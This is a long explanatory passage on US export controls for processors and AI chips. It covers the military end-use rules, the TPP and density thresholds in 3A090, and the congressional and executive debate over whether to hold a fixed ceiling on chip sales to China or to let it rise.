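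**Military end use.** This means building the chip into a military item, or into equipment designed for the use, development, production or deployment of military items. The definition relies on existing lists to settle what is military. They are the State Department's list of weapons, Wassenaar's munitions list, and the parts of the Commerce list reserved for military goods. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 744* (2003) gives examples:

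- cruise missiles, and rocket or missile systems generally
- the electronics of military aircraft and helicopters
- radar for searching, targeting or tracking
- command, control, communications and navigation systems
- drones that can carry out military reconnaissance, surveillance or combat support
- electronic and information warfare systems
- intelligence and surveillance systems suited to military operations

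The supplement's examples of military use are a little broader than the definition. Suppose an engineering firm puts the chips in an ordinary server and uses it to simulate the airflow around a cruise missile. The definition doesn't clearly cover this, because the server is not a military item and wasn't designed for missile work. But the supplement counts "employing" processors in the development of cruise missiles as a military use. The difference rarely matters, because a firm that simulates cruise missiles is almost certainly a military user anyway.

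The term **military end user** covers the armed services, the national guard, the national police, and government intelligence and reconnaissance organizations. It also covers any person or entity "whose actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses. A passport office in Kazakhstan that belongs to the national police is therefore a military end user, and exporting a fast desktop processor for its front counter requires a license. A private company that works on weapons also qualifies, though BIS doesn't say how much of its business that work must make up. This leaves it unclear whether a manufacturer with one small defense contract qualifies, and exporters tend to treat such buyers as military because a mistake is expensive.

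The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose the license requirement by notifying an exporter, even if the exporter has found nothing suspicious. It sent similar notices to Nvidia and AMD about AI chips in 2022. BIS can also amend the regulations to name specific buyers, so that sales to them require a license.

Applications under section 744.17 face a presumption of denial. This is stricter than the general policy BIS set out in the 2007 rule for national security items going to D:1 countries. Under that policy, officials approve an application if the items are for civilian use or would otherwise not add significantly to the country's military potential. Under section 744.17, an applicant has no obvious place to argue that the chip is too slow to matter.

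The rule exempts items for the official use of the US government and of cooperating governments. The exemption is needed because the definition of a military end user isn't limited to foreign armies. Without the exemption, a US military attaché in Kazakhstan would need a license for a replacement processor, and the application would face a presumption of denial.

### What BIS added in 2014

By 2014, a processor could fall outside the military rule because it included encryption. Section 744.17 applied only to chips in 3A991.a.1, and BIS classifies chips with encryption in a different part of its list, under 5A992.c if they are mass-market products and often under 5A002 if they aren't. Chip makers had started to build encryption into ordinary processors, and newer chips were the most likely to have it.

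BIS closed the loophole on December 17, 2014, with *Expansion of the Microprocessor Military End-Use and End-User Control* (2014). It removed the reference to 3A991.a.1, so the rule now applies to any processor above the two limits, whatever its classification. BIS also added a cross-reference to the rule in 12 other entries on the control list, because an exporter who checked only a chip's own entry could easily miss a rule elsewhere in the regulations.

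The same rule covers software and technology for developing or producing these processors. A buyer that can't get the chips may want the designs instead, and BIS had long controlled technology more strictly than hardware. In July 2000, it raised the threshold for chips to 3,500 MTOPS but set the threshold for 32-bit processor technology at 530 MTOPS.

In 2014, BIS also extended section 744.17 to transfers within a country. The section had covered only exports and reexports, so a civilian company in a D:1 country that had lawfully received chips could pass them to that country's army without violating the section. The company now needs a license for that transfer, even if BIS licensed the original export.

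The last change was that the 2014 text overrides any license exception and any "no license required" designation. BIS presented the ban on license exceptions as new, but the 2003 version already contained one. In practice, the change affected encryption chips, which the 2003 ban had not covered and which exporters had been shipping under an exception called ENC.

BIS skipped the usual public comment period for the 2014 rule, arguing that advance warning would have encouraged military buyers and their suppliers to rush orders through. But it let goods already in transit on December 17 proceed under the old terms if they were exported before February 17, 2015.

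### Other licenses an ordinary processor can need

The main military rule for China is now section 744.21 rather than section 744.17, though the two overlap heavily. BIS created section 744.21 in 2007 and expanded it in 2020 to cover Chinese military users as well as military uses. The 2020 change also added all of 3A991 to the list of affected goods.

| | Section 744.17 | Section 744.21 |
|---|---|---|
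| Goods | Processors of at least 5 gigaflops and 32 bits, with related software and technology | A long list of otherwise lightly controlled goods, including all of 3A991 |
| Countries | All of Country Group D:1 | China, Venezuela, Burma, Cambodia and Nicaragua, with wider coverage for Russia and Belarus |
| Military use | Building the chip into military items, or into equipment designed for them | Also anything that supports or contributes to operating, maintaining, repairing or making military items |
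| Review | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

3A991 includes processors with a clock rate above 25 MHz, which covers nearly every processor on the market. An exporter therefore needs a license under section 744.21 to sell even a half-gigaflop chip to a Chinese military buyer, so the 5-gigaflop limit adds very little for China. The limit has more effect in D:1 countries that section 744.21 doesn't cover, such as Kazakhstan. Neither rule requires a license to sell the Kazakh army a slow controller, but an exporter does need one to sell it a laptop processor.

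For some countries, the restrictions apply whoever the buyer is. Since 2022, every item on the Commerce Control List has needed a license for Russia and Belarus, and BIS refuses nearly all applications, although investigators have continued to find US processors in Russian weapons. Cuba, Iran and North Korea are under broad embargoes that cover ordinary processors, and exporters to Iran must also comply with Treasury Department sanctions. Syria has been under similar controls since 2004, though BIS partly relaxed them in 2025. Iraq, Libya and Sudan, which were on the 2003 list, have since come off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism.

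BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that can't receive some or all goods subject to the EAR without a license. For most Chinese companies on the list, those goods include 3A991 processors. This is by far the easiest military control for exporters to apply, because they only have to check a name instead of judging what a customer does.

### Whether a graphics processor counts

Section 744.17 doesn't mention graphics processors. Almost any modern one exceeds 5 gigaflops many times over and works on 32-bit numbers, so whether the section covers it depends on whether it is a "microprocessor".

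The EAR define a microprocessor microcircuit as a chip with an arithmetic logic unit that can execute a series of general-purpose instructions from external storage. Modern graphics processors do this, and programmers use them for weather models, code breaking and AI as well as drawing images. The old entry for fast processors, 3A001.a.3, also suggests a broad reading. In the version that BIS printed in 2003, a note to that entry included digital signal processors, digital array processors and digital coprocessors, and a graphics chip is in effect a coprocessor that works on long arrays of numbers. But BIS did not repeat the note in section 744.17.

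There is some evidence on the other side. Around 2000, the government controlled graphics accelerators separately, in the computer chapter of its list, and rated them by how many vectors they could draw per second. The limit for the civil-use exception rose from 10 million to 75 million vectors per second in the November 1999 rule, and to 100 million in the June 2000 rule. BIS also has a separate paragraph, 3A991.p, for fast chips that the list doesn't specify elsewhere. According to the Federal Register, BIS amended that paragraph in 2023 to match its new AI chip entry, which suggests that it doesn't consider all such chips microprocessors.

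Neither point is very strong. The graphics accelerators of 1999 had mostly fixed functions and could not run general programs, so their separate treatment has little bearing on their successors. Classifying a chip under 3A991.p would not remove it from section 744.17, because BIS stopped tying the section to a particular classification in 2014. The broad reading seems better, though BIS has not settled the matter in the rule's text. An exporter with a real order can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

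The question matters little for China, where section 744.21 already covers graphics chips in 3A991 and the faster AI chips need a license because of the destination alone. It could determine whether a shipment of ordinary gaming chips to the Kazakh defense ministry needs a license.

### The same laptop processor for a school and a radar maker

Suppose a dealer in California has 500 laptop processors to sell. Each has six cores running at 2.5 GHz, and each core completes 16 operations on 64-bit numbers per clock cycle. The processor's speed is therefore 6 × 2.5 × 16 = 240 gigaflops, or 48 times the limit. The chips have built-in encryption, and the dealer classifies them as 5A992.c. Under that classification alone, the dealer doesn't need a license to export them to China.

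The first order comes from a vocational school in Hangzhou, whose students will assemble laptops in an electronics course. The dealer checks the school's name against the Entity List and BIS's list of military end users, reads its website and finds nothing of concern. Neither the school nor the course has a military purpose, so the dealer ships without a license. The dealer would need a license if the buyer were a national police academy, which is part of a military end user, or a university laboratory that designs missile guidance.

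The second order is from a company in Nanjing that makes weather radar for airports and fire-control radar for warships. Radar for targeting is on BIS's list of military end uses, and the company exists partly to build it. The dealer therefore needs a license under both section 744.17 and section 744.21, even for laptops in the company's accounts department. The application will probably be refused. The dealer may also need a third authorization if the company is on the Entity List, to which BIS added two large radar institutes of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group in 2018.

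If the Nanjing company made only weather radar, it could buy the chips as freely as the school. Weather radar also searches and tracks, but it isn't on any of the munitions lists that the definition depends on. From California, the dealer may be unable to tell the two kinds of company apart, and a buyer with a naval contract has an incentive to advertise only its weather business.

Section 744.17 refers to microprocessors, not to the computers that contain them. If the dealer sold 500 finished laptops to the radar maker, it would normally classify them as computers and check section 744.21 and the Entity List for the military controls.

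A dealer that knowingly shipped to the radar maker without a license would risk criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. Prosecutors have an easier case when the buyer is on the Entity List, since they don't have to prove what the buyer intended to do with the goods. The list was the basis of the case against Cadence Design Systems, a US maker of chip-design tools. In July 2025, the Justice Department announced that Cadence had agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military user, the National University of Defense Technology. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015 because it had used American processors to build supercomputers that the US government linked to nuclear weapons work.

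## The case for a fixed ceiling on AI chips

The rules on military users depend on exporters finding out what their customers do, and a buyer such as the Nanjing radar maker has good reason to hide it. In 2022, the US government began to restrict AI chips regardless of the buyer. Supporters of this approach want to deny China any AI chip above a set level of performance. They also want that level to stay fixed as the best American chips improve, so that China falls further behind each year.

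### The August 2022 notices

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a license to sell its A100 chip or its forthcoming H100 to buyers in China, including Hong Kong, or in Russia. The requirement took effect immediately and also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia's rival AMD received a similar notice, which affected its MI250 chip.

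Nvidia disclosed the notice to investors five days later. The company said the government wanted to address the risk that the chips might be put to military use or reach a military user in China or Russia, and that it could lose about $400 million in expected Chinese sales that quarter.

The 5-gigaflop rule addresses the same risk, but the notices were much broader. Nvidia needed a license for every A100 it sold in China, even to a school. But a notice binds only the company that receives it, so another company could still sell an equally fast chip without a license until BIS sent that company a notice too.

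### The October 2022 rule

On October 7, 2022, BIS issued a rule that applied to all exporters. It created ECCN 3A090 for AI chips, and a chip came under the entry only if it met both of these tests:

- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length, was at least 4,800.
- Its connections to other chips, not counting those to its working memory, could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, adding both directions together.

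Both figures closely match those of Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, so BIS had in effect set the ceiling at that chip's level. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connections carry 600 gigabytes a second. The second test reflects how companies train large AI models. They divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so chips with slow connections spend more time waiting.

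Exporters needed a license to send such chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. BIS (2022) expected the new requirements to bring in 1,600 more applications a year. It allowed very few license exceptions, mainly for repairing lawfully exported equipment, updating its software, and supplying US government agencies. The new requirement did not cover deemed exports, so a chip company in California didn't need a license under it to show its designs to a Chinese employee.

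BIS also avoided the loophole it had closed in the microprocessor rule in 2014. A chip that met both tests needed a license even if its built-in encryption put it in a different part of the control list.

Another part of the rule dealt with buyers who might build a very powerful computer out of weaker chips. Exporters needed a license to supply chips, including many ordinary processors, if they knew the chips were going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200,000 trillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a room 65 feet long, 64 feet wide and 10 feet high. The definition counts only operations on these wide numbers, so it fits machines for simulating nuclear explosions better than machines for AI.

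### The October 2023 levels

A chip had to meet both tests, so a maker could stay under the ceiling by slowing only the connections, as Nvidia did with a version of the A100 for China. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test. It kept the 4,800 figure, now expressed as total processing performance (TPP), and added limits on performance density, which is TPP per square millimeter of advanced silicon. The revised entry has an upper tier, 3A090.a, and a lower tier, 3A090.b.

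| Tier | TPP | Performance density | How an exporter could sell a data center chip to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | License only, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License only, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Exception NAC, after notifying BIS |
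| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Exception NAC, after notifying BIS |

Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more belongs in the upper tier, even if its density also fits the last row.

A data center chip with a TPP of 3,000 on 800 square millimeters of silicon has a density of 3.75, which puts it in the lower tier. If the maker fits the same performance onto 500 square millimeters, the density rises to 6 and the chip moves to the upper tier. If the maker spreads it over 2,000 square millimeters, the density falls to 1.5 and the chip is in neither tier.

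The density limits cover some modest chips. Nvidia's L4, a small data center card for running trained models, has a TPP of only about 1,940. But its die measures about 295 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 6.6 and puts it in the upper tier with the H100.

The lower tier also puts the practical ceiling well below 4,800. A data center chip with a TPP just under 2,400 can stay out of both tiers if it has at least 750 square millimeters of silicon, which keeps its density below 3.2. A chip with a higher TPP stays out only if its density is below 1.6. At a TPP of 4,700, that would take more than 2,900 square millimeters, about 3.6 times the area of the H100.

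BIS introduced License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) in 2023. An exporter using it for China had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping. BIS then either allowed the sale or required a license application, which faced a presumption of denial for lower-tier chips too. The exception let BIS examine sales of weaker chips without committing to refuse them. It did not override the separate controls on military users.

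### Which buyers the 2023 rule covered

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the license requirement for AI chips from China and Macau to all of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from close partners such as Israel. The Bureau was concerned that buyers in the added countries would pass chips on to China. It had no general objection to those countries' own companies having the chips, and its review policy reflected this.

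| Buyer | License requirement for 3A090 chips | Lower-tier chips under exception NAC | Review of license applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in Macau or a D:5 country, including China | Yes | After notifying BIS | Presumption of denial |
| A company anywhere else with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | Yes | After notifying BIS | Presumption of denial |
| Other buyers in D:1 or D:4 countries, such as a Vietnamese company in Vietnam | Yes | Without notifying BIS | Presumption of approval |
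| Other buyers elsewhere, such as a German company in Germany | No | Not needed | None |

Russia and a few other D:5 countries face broader sanctions that also apply to these chips. In April 2024, BIS moved the sales that needed no notice into a separate exception called Advanced Computing Authorized.

The headquarters test closed an easy way around the ceiling. Without it, a Chinese cloud company could have set up a subsidiary in Frankfurt and bought H100s there without a license. But the test applied only to buyers of chips, so an American company's data center in Frankfurt could still buy H100s and rent them to the same Chinese company over the internet.

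The AI chips that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes for Nvidia can reach customers without passing through the United States. The 2022 rule therefore included a foreign direct product rule for AI chips bound for China. In 2023, BIS widened that provision to match the new country groups and the headquarters test.

In 2022, BIS extended its license requirements for 28 Chinese organizations on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centers, to cover more foreign-made goods. It explained that many supercomputer parts rely on US technology but are made abroad, where ordinary export controls wouldn't reach them.

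The 2022 rule applies to some Chinese designs too. If a Chinese company uses certain American software to design an AI chip above the limits, it needs a US license to send the design to a factory abroad. The ceiling therefore restricts both the chips China can buy from Nvidia and the chips Chinese companies can have made in Taiwan.

### Why supporters want a ceiling that stays put

Supporters of a fixed ceiling start from the claim that computing power limits how quickly a country can develop AI. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, said in his office's *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025) that the United States leads China in AI "due in large part to our dominance of global compute power".

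Some of the best support for this comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on shipping advanced chips was. *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors strict controls, quotes Lin Junyang, then a leader of Alibaba's AI work. He told a Beijing conference that the American advantage in computing power might be 10 to 100 times. Both men had some reason to stress the shortage, since it makes their models look more impressive, but they were also well placed to know what was holding them back.

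The case also rests on AI's military uses. In its 2022 rule, BIS stated that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and planning, run autonomous systems for jamming and radar, and improve the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the use of AI to monitor and track Chinese citizens. A year later, it added that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve both the design and the use of such weapons. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, described an AI race with China in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) and argued that "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority".

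Supporters of a fixed ceiling argue that it is needed because exporters cannot tell civilian buyers in China from military ones. If they could, they could sell AI chips to Alibaba and refuse the navy, as they do with ordinary processors. Supporters say China has deliberately blurred the distinction through "military-civil fusion", a policy that directs civilian companies and universities to share their work with the armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this policy as a reason for its 2022 rule. Its older controls on people who support weapons programs generally applied only if those people knew what they were contributing to, and the bureau noted that military-civil fusion made this harder to know.

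Promises about who will use a chip are harder to check for AI chips than for weapons parts, a problem the makers of the 5-gigaflop rule didn't face. A processor in a ship's radar has to be on the ship, so someone must physically transfer it to a military user. But a civilian company can train an AI model in its own data center and give the military a copy, or let an army research institute use the chips for a week. The chips stay in the building, where an inspector would find exactly what the export papers described. This is probably the strongest part of the case for treating all Chinese buyers alike.

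In September 2022, a few weeks after the notices, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out the reasoning in a speech. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, so the limits could rise as the technology improved. Sullivan rejected this approach for advanced chips and said that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

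If the ceiling doesn't move, each new generation of American chips widens the gap between what US companies can buy and what Chinese companies can buy legally.

| Nvidia chip | Year announced | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 7.5 |
| B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 11.3 |

An American company with 1,000 B300s has the same total TPP as a Chinese company with 11,250 chips at the ceiling, or 22,500 at the practical limit of 2,400. The Chinese company also has to pay for the extra space, power and cabling, and divide its work among many more chips. The B300's lead over the B200 comes entirely from its 4-bit arithmetic, which is most useful for running finished models.

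The gap matters less if China can make better chips for itself. FDD Action cites estimates by Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. McGuire also estimated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce before 2028 or 2029. If these figures are right, the ceiling keeps China from buying chips that it couldn't replace with its own for years.

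But Huawei's best chips are well above 4,800. Its Ascend 910C reportedly performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500. The ceiling therefore no longer marks the fastest chip a Chinese company can obtain. Its effect now depends on how many chips Huawei can make and how well they work. Supporters who cite only the widening ratio between American chips' TPP and 4,800 overstate that effect.

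### Who supports a ceiling now

In January 2026, BIS allowed case-by-case review for chips as fast as the H200, so the executive branch no longer holds this view in full. The levels in 3A090 still determine which chips need a license, but China should no longer expect a refusal for every chip above them. President Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, from China. This is a kind of ceiling, but it is much higher, and there is no commitment to keep it fixed.

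Support for a lower or more permanent limit is strongest in Congress, where it comes from both parties. Ricketts argued that holding the limits would let American companies "widen our compute lead exponentially". Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said the country could not give China "the technological keys to our future". In November 2026, Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, jointly called on Congress to cut off the ways China gets advanced chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, also strongly supported limits on China's access.

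The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, through FDD Action, has been one of the research institutes most active in arguing for a fixed ceiling. Matt Pottinger, who chairs its China program and was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, told a House committee in January 2026 that AI would determine whether democracies or "an axis of totalitarian regimes" led in nearly all technologies. McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, has also argued for a ceiling.

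The AI company Anthropic has taken a similar position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that well-enforced export controls were the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips. A year later, he compared selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would gain if they had fewer chips, but Amodei could still be right about the military risk.

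Nvidia has long opposed tighter limits, but around the start of December 2026 it signaled that it was open to supporting government limits on sales to US adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. By then, it had almost no revenue from Chinese data centers to lose.

### Bills to write a ceiling into law

BIS can change the ceiling's levels or the review policy without asking Congress, so supporters of a fixed ceiling have tried to put the figures into a statute.

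An early attempt at a fixed ceiling was a Senate amendment to the annual defense bill, printed in September 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). The amendment would have made it US policy to deny export licenses for AI chips rated at 4,800 or above, and to restrict sales of weaker chips to countries of concern while American buyers were still waiting for them. It was part of the GAIN AI Act, which Banks championed. Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final defense bill.

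The proposal closest to a purely fixed ceiling is the *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Ricketts, Coons and four other senators proposed in December. It would require the Commerce Department to refuse every license to sell data center chips above set levels to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies headquartered there. The department could not change the levels for 30 months. After that, it would need a majority vote of an interagency committee to change them and would have to brief Congress first, including on how the change would affect leading Chinese AI companies.

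The SAFE Chips Act starts with the outer edge of the two tiers in 3A090 and adds limits on memory bandwidth, which is how much data a chip can move to and from its memory each second, and on the speed of connections to other chips. The sponsors wanted to keep the restrictions as they were, so they set the memory limit at 4,100 gigabytes a second, just above the 4,000 of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the government was already licensing for China.

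A group of House members introduced a separate bill, the *RESTRICT Act*, to prohibit sales of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern while making it easier to send chips to approved American companies abroad.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, the bill that has come closest to passing, is less absolute. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on December 18, 2025. The committee approved it 42 to 2 in January, Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In April 2026, Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version, whose supporters included three of the SAFE Chips Act's sponsors.

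The Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides AI chips into two groups. The Commerce Department would have to deny every license for a "restricted" chip. It could license other "covered" chips, but only 30 days after sending Congress the application and certifying, among other things, that the buyer would not support China's military or intelligence services. If the buyer's country follows a policy of military-civil fusion, the department would also have to explain how the license conditions address that policy.

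A chip would be restricted if it had a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 21. BIS set the same TPP limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review in January 2026. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a density of about 19.4, would be covered but not restricted. The B200, with a TPP of 36,000, would be restricted.

Much lower limits would apply to any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026. It would be restricted at a TPP of 4,800, or at 2,400 or 1,600 with the lower-tier densities from 3A090. Oddly, the department could license the H200 but would have to refuse a new chip with a TPP of 5,000, less than a third of the H200's. The date makes sense as a way to stop companies from designing new chips for the Chinese market. Above those limits, China could get only models from 2025 or earlier, which would fall further behind every year, as they are meant to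 under a fixed ceiling.

The Senate version would also end existing licenses to export covered chips to countries of concern. The department would have to deny all new applications until two weeks after it gave Congress a strategy for competing with China on AI. It could not change the technical limits until two years after delivering the strategy. FDD Action endorsed the bill, while the White House's AI adviser criticized the House version, according to Lawfare.

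In July 2026, Banks got his bill into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. The version the House passed had no comparable provisions, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep his. Support for the bill grew in November after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, though the scandal had little to do with where to set the limits.

In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include the measure in the final text of the defense bill, with minimal changes. As it stood then, the measure would bar sales of chips of Blackwell's caliber to China for at least 18 months. No statute fixes a ceiling until the House and Senate pass the bill and the president signs it. Congress has passed a version of the defense bill every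 year for about half a century.

### What happens when a gaming card reaches the ceiling

Ordinary PCs kept exceeding the old MTOPS limits until the government dropped those limits for civilian buyers in 2003. Critics of a fixed TPP limit can reasonably expect consumer hardware to outgrow it too, and gaming cards already have. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2020, the RTX 3090, had a TPP of about 2,300. Its successor, the RTX 4090, came out in the same month as the October 2022 rule and had a TPP of about 5,300. The RTX 5090 of 2025 reached about 6,700. Its laptop version has a TPP of about 3,650, so gaming laptops may be one generation from reaching the limit.

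BIS dealt with this in 2023 by taking a chip's intended market into account. 3A090 doesn't cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800, whatever its density, if the maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. If such a chip has a TPP of 4,800 or above, it is in the upper tier, but the exporter can use exception NAC instead of applying for a license that BIS would probably refuse.

How a card is marketed makes a large difference just below the limit. The RTX 4080, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8.2, which would have put it in the upper tier if Nvidia had marketed it for data centers. As a gaming card, it needed no license under the AI chip rule, while the L4, a much slower data center card, faced a presumption of denial.

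The exception is of limited use for cards above the limit, because a manufacturer that ships thousands of cards to shops doesn't want to notify BIS of each order and wait 25 days. Nvidia stopped selling the RTX 4090 in mainland China and released a slightly slower version instead.

The SAFE Chips Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act go further than BIS by excluding all chips not designed or marketed for data centers, whatever their TPP. BIS could still control a fast gaming card under its own rules, but the statutory ceiling would not apply. This exclusion addresses the objection about consumer products but creates a new weakness, because a buyer can put a gaming card in a server. In late 2023, workshops in China were refitting RTX 4090s with coolers that let them work side by side in AI servers.

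## The case for selling chips a generation or two behind

If the export limit never rises, American companies will eventually have no AI chip they can legally sell that a Chinese data center would buy. Chinese companies would then buy from Huawei and write their software for Huawei's chips. People who think this would harm the United States want the limit to rise as American chips improve, staying a generation or two behind the best. China could buy older American chips, and only the United States and its partners would get the newest ones.

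This resembles the approach Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022, when he said a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough. The Trump administration returned to that approach in steps, starting in July 2025.

### How selling to a rival is supposed to help

The main argument is that switching from Nvidia to Huawei means redoing software, so a Chinese company that can still buy Nvidia chips, even old ones, may put off the switch. Programmers usually work with Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of programming tools that Nvidia launched in 2007 for its own products. A company that moves to Huawei has to rewrite the code it tuned for CUDA, retrain its engineers and track down faults that Nvidia's customers dealt with years ago. The more code it has, the more the move costs. When companies delay, Huawei loses revenue it could have spent on better chips, and it loses customers who would have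 found the faults in its software.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States would sell China only its fourth-best chip, but would sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, spoke more cautiously in January 2026, saying that selling Nvidia's H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

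Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to describing a limit that keeps rising. In November 2025, he suggested that the United States might eventually sell China Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's best, once the company had chips several steps more advanced.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years in favor of selling chips to China. In May 2025, he told investors that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", as quoted in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In April 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang also had a lot of money at stake. He valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, and China's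 share of Nvidia's revenue had fallen from 26% in 2021 to less than 8% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025).

Huang also argues that China's armed forces don't need his chips. In May 2026, he said that China had "more than ample" technology for its national security needs, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. If he is right, selling chips to Alibaba adds little to China's military power. But this argument is somewhat at odds with the rest of his case, because a country with plenty of its own chips has little reason to come to depend on Nvidia's.

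Dario Amodei of Anthropic shares Huang's concern about Chinese chipmakers but, unlike Huang, argued in January 2026 that American sales would boost China's chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). One way to test who is right would be to let Chinese companies buy American chips freely for a few years and see whether they ordered fewer Chinese ones.

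### The return of the H20 in 2025

The first step concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. The government halted its sales to China in April 2025 by requiring a license. Three months later, the government assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from selling AI chips in China (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). President Trump said that he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had negotiated a lower share. AMD accepted the same terms for the MI308, its chip for China.

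The legal basis for this was doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging a fee for a license application. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive 15% or more of the revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it.

The government would have received little anyway. Asianet Newsable reported that Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion. A 15% share of the H20 sales comes to about $7.5 million. By then, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

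### The H200 decision and the 25% charge

On December 8, 2025, about six weeks after meeting President Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same processor as the 2022 H100 but more and faster memory. Its TPP of 15,832 is more than six times the H20's.

Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China, but not of Blackwell or its successor, Rubin. Officials seem to have concluded that this could slow China's push for chip independence without giving up the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Nvidia had also asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

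The government's share rose from 15% to 25%, and the government now collects it at the border. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and ships them to the United States for inspection, and the importer pays a 25% duty before they go on to China. Trump imposed the duty in a proclamation on January 14, 2026, which exempted chips for American data centers. The detour through the United States probably has a legal purpose as well as a practical one, since the Constitution allows taxes on imports.

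Trump had originally promised 25% of the proceeds, which he called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A tariff and a share of the proceeds can yield different amounts. If a chip enters the United States at a declared value of $24,000 and sells in China for $30,000, a 25% tariff is $6,000 and a 25% share of the proceeds is $7,500.

### The two limits in the January 2026 rule

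BIS put the H200 decision into the regulations on January 15, 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This bandwidth is the total across all the chip's links to its working memory, including memory outside the chip's package.

The table tests four chips against both limits, using the makers' figures for memory bandwidth.

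| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in gigabytes a second (limit 6,500) | Review of an application for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
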